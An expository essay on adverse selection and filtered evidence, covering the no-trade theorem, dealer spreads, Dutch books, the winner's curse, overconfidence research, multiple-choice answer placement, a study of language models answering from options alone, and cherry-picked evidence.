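The contract might also depend on information that affects nobody's wealth or needs, such as the wording of a crop report. The parties can remove this dependence by replacing the payments with their averages for each size of harvest. If they dislike risk and agree on what the reports mean, they will like the averaged contract at least as much. So before any information arrived, there was a trade that would have benefited someone and harmed nobody, which contradicts the first condition.

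Milgrom and Stokey also give an example in which two people each have good reason to bet, until they think about why the other is willing. Someone draws one of five cards. The table shows how often E is true and how often it is false over 100 draws. Alice and Bob each get a hint about the card and know what hints the other might get.

| Card | E true | E false | Alice's hint | Bob's hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
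| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Alice wins a dollar from Bob if E is true and pays him a dollar if it's false. The card is 3. Alice's hint is "3 or 4", so she thinks E is true with probability 2/3 and wants to bet. Bob's hint is "2 or 3", so he thinks E is false with probability 2/3 and wants to bet too.

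Thinking one step ahead doesn't help Alice, because she finds that Bob would accept whether the card was 3 or 4. If it was 4, his hint would be "4 or 5", which makes E false with probability 5/9. So she seems to learn nothing from his willingness to accept.

But suppose the card was 1. Bob would know this and refuse. So if Alice's hint was "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the card would have to be 2, and E would probably be false. She should therefore refuse after that hint. By the same reasoning, Bob should refuse after "4 or 5", since Alice would refuse if the card was 5, and card 4 is bad for him. Now Alice can return to her actual hint, "3 or 4". Bob would refuse if the card was 4, so his willingness means that it is 3, and E is as likely to be true as false. She has nothing to gain from the bet, and even a slight dislike of risk is enough reason to decline it. (Milton Harris named the result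 after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.)

People do trade, so at least one condition must often fail. The first condition fails when someone has a reason to trade besides information. A farmer may want to insure against a fall in the price of wheat, or a retired couple may need cash. It also fails when two people with different priors meet for the first time, since they haven't yet had a chance to bet on their disagreement.

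The second condition fails for people who enjoy gambling. The third fails if people interpret the same news differently, for example because one of them thinks a poll is biased. In the slides *Trade and Information*, Morris separates this condition from the stronger assumption that traders share a prior about everything. The fourth fails if people stop reasoning too early, as Alice did when she thought only one step ahead.

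Milgrom and Stokey acknowledge that the theorem makes it hard to explain why anyone would pay for information they can't profit from. They say the answer depends on how prices form.

### Why dealers quote two prices

A share dealer quotes an ask, the price at which he will sell, and a lower bid, the price at which he will buy. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this gap would exist even if the dealer had no costs and made no profit.

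Suppose a dealer trades an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Of the dealer's customers, 20 percent know its value, and they buy if it's worth 100 and sell if it's worth 0. The other 80 percent trade because they have savings to invest or bills to pay, and they are equally likely to buy or sell. The next customer therefore wants to buy with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the asset is worth 100, and 0.4 if it's worth 0.

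A request to buy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of 100. It raises the probability that the asset is worth 100 from 0.5 to 0.6, and so raises its expected value from 50 to 60. A request to sell lowers its expected value to 40. The dealer breaks even by setting his ask at 60 and his bid at 40, and the gap of 20 comes entirely from the information in customers' requests.

We can check this by imagining 1,000 customers, each asking about a different asset of this kind. About 500 want to buy. Of these, 400 know nothing and pay 60 for something worth 50 on average, so the dealer makes 4,000 from them. The other 100 pay 60 for something worth 100, so he loses 4,000 to them. The same happens with the sellers.

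The dealer sets both prices before he knows whether the customer wants to buy or sell, but each price already allows for what he would learn from a request to trade at it. He therefore has no reason to regret the trade when he learns the customer's choice.

After one purchase, he raises his estimate to 60 and his ask to about 69. A sale would then return his estimate to 50. Once purchases outnumber sales by ten, he is 98 percent sure that the asset is worth 100. Informed customers can profit in the meantime, which gives people a reason to gather information, but their trades gradually reveal what they know.

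*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account in which a dealer with a wider gap loses less to informed customers and makes more from the rest. This holds only while the rest keep trading. Suppose half of the uninformed buyers will pay no more than 55 and the other half no more than 65, with matching limits for sellers. At an ask of 60, the first half leave. A third of the remaining customers are now informed, so the dealer has to raise his ask to 67. The other half then leave too, and the only remaining buyers are those who know that the asset is worth 100.

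Glosten and Milgrom point out that this is the same problem Akerlof described. They add that once such a market closes, there are no trades to reveal what the informed traders know, so it stays closed until they leave or their information comes out another way.

### Bets as a measure of belief

Bets can also measure belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes one way to do this, using a betting quotient, which is the price of a bet divided by what it pays if it wins. If Bob thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, his quotient for rain is 0.6. He is supposed to be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price.

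If a bettor's quotients violate the laws of probability, an opponent can make a Dutch book against him, which is a set of bets that loses him money whatever happens. For example, he might buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 60 cents each. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1.

Bob can mean his stated odds and still refuse a bet at them, as Halpern and Tuttle's covered coin shows. Suppose he offers to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Carol, who has looked at the coin, will pick the winning side and take 50 cents from him every time. Yet there is nothing wrong with his probabilities, and his offer doesn't allow a Dutch book.

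Refusing Carol's bet is also coherent. Bob gives heads a probability of 0.5, but the value of a ticket he buys from her depends on the probability of heads given that she chose to sell it, which is zero. If he thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that she has looked, and that otherwise she would choose a side at random, he is in the dealer's position. He should pay no more than 40 cents for the ticket and sell it for no less than 60, even though he still gives heads a probability of 0.5.

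The statistician Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting approach, recognized that the opponent might be better informed, which would turn the measurement into a game. One defence of the standard argument is that it assumes an opponent who knows no more than Bob. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes this opponent as a "cunning bookie". He can profit from the two rain tickets by cunning alone, without knowing anything about the weather. If he knows no more than Bob, his choice of bets is not evidence about the outcome, and Bob has no reason to quote two prices.

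Someone who gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each could avoid a Dutch book by saying that he doesn't bet with strangers, but suspicion of the bookie could not justify a price of 60 cents for each one-dollar ticket. This kind of Dutch book needs prices that add up to more than a dollar, and fear of an informed opponent would make him offer less for each ticket. Bob's cautious prices for heads and tails are 40 cents each, so he would pay 80 cents for a certain dollar. The excuse can also be tested by covering the coin before anyone looks at it and seeing whether he will bet then.

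De Finetti also used scoring rules, the general name for penalties such as the squared one, which need no opponent. If Bob believes that E has probability p but reports q, his expected squared penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on what he reports, and the second is zero only if he reports p. So he does best to be honest, and nobody gets to choose the other side of a bet against him. (Prediction markets bring that choice back, since their traders decide which side to take.)

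A scoring rule doesn't stop someone from choosing which claim to ask about, though. If an experimenter has looked in ten boxes and asks about box 4 because it's full, Bob's most accurate report is his probability after allowing for her choice. She may think she has measured his prior when she has measured how he interprets her question. She can avoid this by choosing the box before she looks.

### Buying a company

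Akerlof's used-car market is a good test of whether people allow for adverse selection. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, turned it into a problem with one buyer and one seller. Thaler (1988) describes this problem in *The Winner's Curse*.

You represent a company that wants to buy another. Depending on the result of an oil exploration project, the target's shares are worth between $0 and $100 each under its current management, with every value equally likely. They are worth 50 percent more under yours. You have to make an offer before the result is known. The target will know the result when it decides, and will accept any offer that at least matches what the shares are worth under its current management. How much do you offer?

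The target accepts a $60 bid only if its shares are worth $60 or less to it. Such shares are worth $30 on average to the target and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. In general, an accepted bid of b buys shares worth an average of 0.75b to the buyer, so the best bid is nothing. Most people instead reason that the shares are worth $50 on average to the target, and so $75 to them, and that a $60 bid should therefore make money.

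Samuelson and Bazerman gave the problem to 123 people with no money at stake and 66 who could win or lose money. In both groups, more than 90 percent made a positive bid, and most bid between $50 and $75. The group playing for money bid slightly less.

Practice helped very little. In another experiment that Thaler reports, 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the true value after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less, and the others' average bid rose slightly in the last few rounds. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991), in *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, attribute such losses to negotiators' failure to use the information in their opponents' decisions. The feedback may also have been hard to learn from, because about a third of accepted bids make a profit and rejected bids cost nothing. Someone who always bids $60 would still profit in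 about four rounds out of 20.

The same mistake occurs in auctions, where winning is evidence that the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In 48 auctions of jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, students' guesses of the value averaged $5.13. But the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winners tended to be people who had guessed too high.

### Cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) proposes a general account of these mistakes. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often other players will take each action, but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the other players know. The model predicts trade in some cases where the no-trade theorem rules it out. In the card example, Alice and Bob would both accept the bet, since neither would fully consider why the other was willing to bet.

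When buying the company, a fully cursed bidder knows that the target will accept a bid of b with probability b/100, but thinks the shares are worth $75 to him on average whether it accepts or not. He therefore chooses b to maximize

(b/100) × (75 − b)

which gives a bid of $37.50. The model therefore explains why people bid at all, but most of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects bid considerably more than this.

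Eyster and Rabin also found that a degree of cursedness fits a broad range of experiments better than ordinary equilibrium does. Their model includes ordinary equilibrium as a special case, so it could not fit worse. The more interesting question is whether people really misjudge other people.

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) tested this by removing the seller. Participants saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, which the computer then shuffled face down. Each participant chose a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The best bid is still zero, but there is no other person whose knowledge participants could overlook.

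Even so, only 8 to 40 percent of bids were zero, depending on the instructions and on whether participants had already played a simpler version, and the average bid was between 29 and 39. In the simpler version, half of the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99, so a bid of 99 was equally likely to gain 49.5 or lose 99. A fully cursed bidder would value the average card at about 74 and so wouldn't bid 99, but many participants did.

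When Charness and Levin offered other people the same choices as plain lotteries, with the prizes and probabilities written out, about 80 percent chose correctly. So most people don't want the gamble when they can see what it is. They seem to have trouble imagining a future event, such as their bid succeeding, and working out what they would learn from it.

If that is right, people should do better when they receive an offer than when they make one, because the offer has already happened and they don't have to imagine it. Some evidence supports this. Bidders in laboratory auctions make smaller mistakes when they can watch their rivals than when everyone submits a sealed bid. Some of the students who considered a hostile game-show host took her offer of $100 as a reason not to switch. And according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*,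 most negotiators who imagine buying a rug for far less than they expected feel uneasy afterwards. Bob could try to feel that unease before he bids, by supposing that the seller has just said yes and considering whether he still wants the rug.

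## Test questions and trick questions

When a seller immediately accepts an offer for a rug, the buyer has reason to think he overvalued it. Being asked a quiz question can likewise be evidence that Bob's reasoning will lead him to the wrong answer. This depends on how he would reach his answer, so the same question may not be such evidence for someone who reasons differently.

Rome is more than a degree farther north than New York, but most people asked which city is farther north think of New York's winters and say New York. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, point out that a general-knowledge test is likely to include this question because almost everyone gets it wrong, but is not likely to include one about Berlin and Rome.

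Suppose the setter, the person who chooses the questions, tosses a coin to decide which city to name first. Her question then gives no evidence about the answer to someone who knows nothing about either city. But Bob was about to rely on the winters, and he learns from the question that they may be a poor guide to this pair, so Rome is more likely than he thought. The game with ten boxes didn't require separating evidence about the answer from evidence about the person answering, because everyone had the same reason to say no.

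### A cue that usually works

A cue here means any fact that points Bob towards an answer. Suppose his cue for comparing cities is right for 800 of 1,000 pairs and wrong for the other 200. If the setter draws pairs at random, Bob will be right 80 percent of the time.

Now suppose she has noticed where people go wrong, and is four times as likely to choose a pair if the cue fails for it. She might use 1 in 100 of the pairs for which the cue works and 4 in 100 of the others, which gives 8 pairs of each kind. The cue is then right for only half of her questions. If she is nine times as likely to choose a pair for which the cue fails, she asks about 8 questions where it works and 18 where it fails. The cue is then right for 8 questions out of 26, or about 31 percent, so Bob should give the opposite of the answer it suggests.

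In general, if the cue is right for a share c of all items, and the setter is k times as likely to choose an item if the cue fails, the odds that it is right for an item she has chosen are

[c / (1 − c)] × (1 / k)

Reversing pays when k is greater than c/(1 − c).

| Cue is right for this share of all items | Share of chosen items, k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 9 | Reversing pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
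| 60% | 43% | 27% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 67% | 50% | 31% | 4 |
| 95% | 90% | 83% | 68% | 19 |

If a setter even slightly prefers trick questions, a weak cue can point to the wrong answer more often than the right one, though a strong cue stays useful despite a good deal of such selection. If Bob remembers the latitudes of both cities, he can ignore the setter's motives.

A question can also be hard without being misleading. If the setter asks about two towns Bob has never heard of, he has no cue, says he is 50 percent sure, and is right half the time. That lowers his score, but he knows he is guessing. If he relies on his usual cue and the setter is four times as likely to choose any given pair for which it fails as any given pair for which it works, he is also right half the time, but he thinks he is right 80 percent of the time.

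### A setter who can choose any item

Suppose the setter gains whenever Bob is wrong, knows where his cue fails, and can ask about any pair she likes. Let q be the probability that she picks a pair for which it fails, and s the probability that Bob reverses his answer. Then

P(Bob is right) = (1 − q)(1 − s) + qs

If Bob always follows the cue, she sets q to 1, and if he always reverses it, she sets q to 0. He is always wrong in both cases. This is the same game as the one with Carol's coin, including the regress of trick and double trick. In equilibrium, both choose at random with probability 1/2, and Bob is right half the time.

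The cue's 80 percent record doesn't appear in the formula. The rarity of exceptions doesn't matter, as long as the setter can find one when she wants it. The cue is worthless to Bob here, although it would be useful to him anywhere else.

The cue regains some value if she has to ask a lot of questions. With 200 exceptions among 1,000 pairs, she can hold Bob to 50 percent in a test of up to 400 different pairs. In a test of 500, the cue must work for at least 300, so he can get at least 60 percent right by always following it. If she has to use all 1,000, he is back to 80 percent.

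Few real question setters want people to fail. A teacher may choose exceptions to a cue because they separate students who know the answer from those relying on the cue. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the practice common and quite reasonable for testing people's limits. It becomes a problem when someone uses the same questions to measure how well people judge their own knowledge.

### Are people overconfident, or are the questions unrepresentative?

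Psychologists have often asked people to choose between two answers and say how sure they are, from 50 percent for a guess to 100 percent for certainty. On average, people were more confident than their scores justified. By 1990 many researchers considered this overconfidence a stable flaw in human judgment, and warnings and rewards had done little to reduce it.

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed that people's confidence was sound, but that researchers had tested it on unrepresentative questions. In their theory, someone who can't recall an answer looks for a cue and gives that cue's accuracy as their confidence. For example, one cue to the size of a West German city was whether it had a team in the top football league. Among cities with more than 100,000 people, if only one of a pair had a team, it was the larger city 91 percent of the time. Someone who uses this cue and claims to be 91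 percent sure will be right about that often if the pairs are a fair sample.

They tested this with 80 students in Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities of that size and asked the students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. They also asked 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment, with 97 new students, used 21 cities and the same general-knowledge questions.

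| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| General knowledge, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |

Overconfidence largely disappeared for the random pairs. A little remained in the second experiment, where 60 of the 97 students were overconfident about the cities, more than chance would explain.

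The two sets also differed in subject, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city pairs that students had found as hard as the general-knowledge questions. The students were about as overconfident on these pairs as on the general-knowledge questions. By choosing these pairs, the researchers acted as the setter who knows where people go wrong. Their result shows that selection is enough to produce overconfidence, but not that earlier researchers had selected their questions this way.

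The students also estimated how many questions they had got right in each block of 50. For general knowledge, they guessed about 25 on average and got about 26. But if they were 67 percent sure of each answer on average, they should have expected 33. For the random city pairs, they guessed about 27 and got about 36. They seem to have expected the usual kind of test in both cases. They also seem to have allowed for how the setter chooses questions when they estimated their total, but not when they judged each answer.

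Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes brings an atypical bottle to test him. He may be fairly sure of each wine's origin, such as Portugal, and still expect to be wrong more often than his confidence in each judgment implies.

They don't consider this a violation of probability theory, because on some views probabilities apply only to long runs and not to single events. But if Bob is going to use his confidence to make a bet, his probabilities should sum to the number of answers he expects to get right. If he expects 25 out of 50, they must average 50 percent. In the second experiment, the researchers told students that, for instance, 80 percent of the answers they gave with 80 percent confidence should be right, but the gap remained. Most students explained afterwards that they had been certain of particular answers and knew some of them would be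 wrong, but couldn't tell which. Bob can lower his confidence in all his answers without knowing which are wrong.

In the first experiment, half of the students had also read a warning that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but it did not affect their confidence. A warning about the setter might have been more useful, because heeding the general warning would have made students underconfident about the random city pairs.

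### Difficulty or selection?

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the general-knowledge questions were harder. Earlier studies had repeatedly found more overconfidence on hard questions than on easy ones, so the difference in difficulty (53 versus 72 percent correct) might explain the whole result. Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. People got 68, 51 and 49 percent right, respectively, and were overconfident even though no one had chosen misleading pairs.

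The cue theory can accommodate this. Someone who judged a state's level of education by its famous universities, and overestimated how well that works, would be overconfident no matter who chose the questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues allow for this kind of error as well as for unrepresentative questions, and expect good calibration only where people have been able to learn how reliable their cues are.

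Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist, had been developing similar ideas, and in a 1994 paper he attributed overconfidence to experimenters' informal selection of almanac questions. He found almost no overconfidence when the questions were sampled at random. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed the studies that had used two-choice questions. They counted a sample as random only if the researchers reported drawing the questions at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world.

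| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | 95 | 35 |
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence in hard samples, matched at 65% correct | 10 points | 5 points |

People were equally confident about both kinds of question but did worse on the selected ones, as we would expect if the setters had picked questions where a good cue fails. The last row addresses Griffin and Tversky's objection by comparing selected and random samples that were equally hard. Overconfidence was still twice as high on the selected ones, but the comparison includes only 12 random samples. The choice of misleading questions also can't explain the 5 points of overconfidence that remain on the random samples.

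Juslin and colleagues argue that much of the link between difficulty and overconfidence comes from the way researchers measure them. Suppose Bob is purely guessing but marks the confidence scale carelessly. Because the scale starts at 50 percent, he can only err upwards, which makes him look overconfident. When he is certain, any error must be downwards. In two of Griffin and Tversky's topics, people were right 49 and 51 percent of the time, so they had almost no room to appear underconfident.

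Luck has a similar effect. If people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the set looks harder and the people look more overconfident, because the same score goes into both measures. In a 1999 paper, Klayman and colleagues avoided this by using some questions to measure difficulty and others to measure overconfidence. Across eight topics, they found no significant link between difficulty and overconfidence.

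Juslin and colleagues made both corrections to 17 random samples from their own laboratory. For questions that people get right half the time, the uncorrected trend across all 35 random samples predicts about 12 points of overconfidence, while the corrected trend across those 17 samples predicts 3. They warn that errors may build up when one correction follows another, and their margin of error is wide enough to allow a moderate effect of difficulty.

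Sports forecasts provide a different kind of test, because nobody knows the answers when choosing the questions. In 1987 Ronis and Yates found that people were more overconfident about general knowledge than about upcoming basketball games, even though they got more of the general-knowledge questions right. Difficulty would predict the reverse. Gigerenzer and colleagues remark that only a clairvoyant could select games for being misleading. (That is a slight exaggeration, since someone who knew which teams the fans overrate could do so too.)

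Selection therefore seems to account for most of the average overconfidence on two-choice general-knowledge questions, though researchers still disagree about how much of the rest is real. Other kinds of question give different results. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports 10 to 15 percent overconfidence in studies where people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and others' behaviour. Selection is less likely to explain this, because a setter can't easily choose misleading questions about things that haven't happened yet.

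People also tend to be too sure when they give a range, such as the years between which they are 90 percent certain an event took place. Klayman and colleagues found more overconfidence with ranges than with two-choice questions. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of this difference to random error in people's judgments and the way it interacts with the format, but they find that a modest bias remains. Excessive certainty is now usually called overprecision, a term from Moore and Healy (2008), who criticize researchers for routinely assuming that different kinds of overconfidence have the same cause. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, still treat overprecision as common and cite Klayman and colleagues among their evidence. So Bob shouldn't conclude from the German cities that he can trust his confidence whenever the questions are fair.

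### Where setters hide the right answer

In a multiple-choice test, the setter also decides where to put the right answer, and that choice can help someone who doesn't know the answer. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2001), in *Guess Where*, found that people writing a single question prefer to put the right answer in the middle positions rather than at the ends, by up to three or four to one. People guessing at a single question prefer the middle by a similar margin. A guesser who shares the setter's habit will therefore do better than chance without knowing why.

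Testing agencies remove most of this bias by spreading the right answers evenly over the positions, but it still affects test takers. According to the journal version, *Guess where* (2003), about 55 percent of the wrong answers that people choose in a typical four-choice test are in the two middle positions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Questions with the right answer in the middle are easier and worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones.

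Spreading the answers evenly creates a new clue, though. If each position has to be right equally often, a candidate who knows every answer but one can work out where the last one must be. In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) looked for signs of this in ten real SATs (the American college admission test) from a 1997 book. The right answer was never in the same position more than three times in a row, although about seven longer runs would be expected by chance. On five-choice questions, it was in the same position as the previous right answer 16 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

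They suggest exploiting this with what they call the Underdog strategy. Candidates answer every question they can, count how often they have used each position, and give the least-used one for all the rest. In simulations, candidates who knew half the answers guessed right on 26 percent of the remaining verbal questions, instead of 20 percent. Across all the levels of knowledge they simulated, the strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score, on a scale from 200 to 800, which they note is about 50 percent more than the estimated benefit of coaching.

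The better solution is to choose each position at random. A run of four Cs is then no evidence about the next answer, even if it looks suspicious. Random placement is the setter's side of an equilibrium, so she can announce it without helping anyone guess. No rule based on position does better or worse than chance, so guessers lose nothing by ignoring position and thinking about the question. Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation switched to random positions in 1999 because of this research. Its old rules for a 25-question section had allowed only about 17 percent of the sequences that chance would produce.

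### Answering without the question

The wrong options can also contain clues, because the setter chooses them to fit a particular question. Suppose Bob sees the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminium" but not the question. He might guess that it was "Which of these is a renewable resource?" and pick trees. It could have been "Which of these is a metal?", but a setter seems less likely to choose these four options for that question.

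Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three standard tests. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, got 55.7 percent right on ARC, a test of school science where random guessing would get about 25 percent.

The researchers also compared models answering directly with models that wrote out their reasoning first. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test when the models were given the whole question, but in only 15 when they were given just the options. Longer reasoning hardly helped when the models had only the options.

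The models may have guessed only because the instructions told them to use any strategy necessary. When the researchers added "I don't know" as an option, the ARC scores of six models that reasoned before answering changed by −4 to +1 points. More standard instructions lowered some scores by up to 7 points, apparently because the models declined to answer more often. All the scores remained far above chance.

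To see how the models did this, the researchers read 180 samples of their reasoning on ARC. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, for example picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct it, their version matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if they answered correctly and 9 percent of the time if they answered wrongly.

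A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues tested it. More than 90 percent of the time, GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked. They also altered 42 questions that models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing it with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. Because of these results, the researchers treat the reasoning as soft evidence, but they don't claim to have proved that it is faithful.

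They conclude that answering correctly without the question isn't always a sign of a flaw in the test or the model, since working out a missing question takes skill and often knowledge of the subject. That seems right for the trees, but they can't rule out that some models had seen the questions in training. A model that remembered a question would also reconstruct it well and then answer correctly, so the 83 percent doesn't show whether the models worked out the questions or remembered them. Repeating the experiment with newly written questions would be a better test.

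If a test-taker can score well by seeing only the options, the test isn't measuring quite what its setter intended. The setter can make the options less revealing by choosing ones that are more alike. One question, about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out, which was wrong.

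## Questioners and advocates who select what to bring up

A test setter chooses the options but leaves Bob to find the answer. An advocate wants him to reach a particular answer, and she can often lead him there without lying, by choosing which facts to mention and which questions to ask. Filtered evidence is true evidence that someone selected for its effect on Bob's belief.

*The Bottom Line*, an essay by the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a clever arguer of this kind. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The arguer offers her services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Above this, she lists every sign in its favour, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out every sign that favours box A.

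Her conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. That could still be a clue to the diamond, if owners with a good case tend to bid more or less than owners with a bad one. But the blue stamp is real, and Bob can't inspect the boxes himself. If he has to update on every true fact she tells him, she can apparently make him believe whatever she likes.

### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky's sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), answers this with a simpler case. Alice has a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and Bob thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. She flips it ten times and tells him that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads.

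Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them, so naive updating on three heads multiplies the odds by 8. But the correct factor could be almost anything, depending on how Alice chose which flips to report.

| How Alice chooses what to report | What Bob learns about the other flips | Odds multiplied by | P(coin favours heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks flips 4, 6 and 9 before tossing | Nothing | 8 | 0.89 |
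| Picks three heads at random, if there are at least three | Very little | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| Reports the first three heads | Flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails | 1/8 | 0.11 |
| Reports every head | All seven were tails | 1/16 | 0.06 |

If Bob updates naively, Alice can convince him of anything by choosing what to report. Suppose she flips a coin 30 times and gets 10 heads and 20 tails. She can convince him at odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin favours heads by reporting only the heads, or at about a million to one that it favours tails by reporting only the tails.

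This stops working once Bob conditions on her selection rule. If he knows that there were 30 flips and that she reports every head, he can count the other 20 as tails. He then gets odds of 1,024 to 1 that the coin favours tails, the same as if she had shown him every flip. If he doesn't know her rule, he can treat it as part of her type, though there may be too many possible rules to work through.

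Selected evidence can be informative even to someone who doesn't know exactly how it was selected. *Deception by cherry picking*, an online post, describes 2,000 tosses of a coin that favours tails, from which someone picks 100 that include 70 heads. Treated as a random sample, these would multiply the odds that the coin favours heads by about a trillion, but anyone could find such a sample in 2,000 tosses. If the 100 tosses had to be consecutive, there would be only 1,901 blocks to choose from, and the coin would produce a block with 70 or more heads in fewer than one in a billion series of 2,000 tosses.

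The general rule conjectured in the post is that the more briefly you can describe which tosses are in a sample, the more of its naive strength as evidence survives selection by an adversary. This can't hold for every adversary, because Bob might know of one who shows such a block only when the coin favours tails. The rule seems a reasonable guide if she would be at least as keen to show the block when the coin favours heads.

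### When the arguer stops talking

The boxes work much like the coin. Suppose there are ten signs, each favouring box B with probability 2/3 if B has the diamond and 1/3 if it doesn't. The arguer mentions all the signs that favour B, in random order. Bob starts with a probability of 0.5 that B has the diamond.

| Points she has made | P(diamond in B), before Bob knows whether she has more | P(diamond in B), if she stops there |
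|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky describes the same pattern. Bob's probability for box B rises while the arguer talks, because each new point rules out the possibility that she had fewer. It drops when she says "Therefore", because Bob then learns that she has no more points to make. In this example, she has to make at least six points for Bob to end up more confident in box B than he was at the start.

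Another commenter thought Bob should lower his probability for box B as soon as he knows she will argue for it. A third replied that if lightning struck her just after she announced her conclusion, Bob would have no reason to move from 0.5, since he wouldn't know how good her case was. The same commenter added that Bob can sometimes lower his probability before she finishes, because people tend to begin with their best arguments.

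Yudkowsky also warns against using an advocate's selection of facts as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. If Bob follows a dispute closely, he probably knows the best arguments on his own side and has already counted them. An opponent's one-sided case then gives him no reason to assume that more facts favour him, and he should count any fact in it that is new to him. He is most at risk of being misled when he is new to the subject and hears only one side.

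### Why silence can be damning

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists now call the unravelling argument. By this argument, someone who can't lie but can stay silent may end up revealing everything.

Suppose restaurants have hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common. Each restaurant knows its score and can post an official certificate of it in the window for free or post nothing, but it can't forge one. Customers will pay a dollar for each point they expect a restaurant to have.

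1. If every window were bare, customers would expect a score of 3 and pay $3. Restaurants with a 4 or a 5 could get more by displaying their certificates.
2. Once they do, a bare window means a score of 1, 2 or 3, and is worth $2. Restaurants with a 3 now display theirs.
3. A bare window then means a 1 or a 2, and is worth $1.50, so restaurants with a 2 display theirs.
4. Only restaurants with a 1 are left, and it makes no difference to them whether they display their certificates.

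Customers judge a restaurant that doesn't post its score by the average score of all the restaurants that don't. Unless these all have the same score, the best of them is above the average and gains by posting. The same averaging drove the best sellers out of Akerlof's used-car market until it collapsed, but the best restaurants can prove their quality and keep selling. Customers don't need to watch restaurants post their scores in rounds. If they can follow the argument, they will immediately assume that a restaurant with no score in its window has a 1.

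The argument depends on several conditions, and silence is weaker evidence of bad news when one of them fails. Displaying a certificate has to be free or nearly free. If it cost 60 cents, a restaurant with a 2 wouldn't pay to raise its price from $1.50 to $2. Customers must also agree about what counts as good news. If half of them want spicy food and half want mild, a restaurant that leaves spice off its menu isn't hiding something both groups would dislike. Customers also have to know that certificates exist and notice when one is missing.

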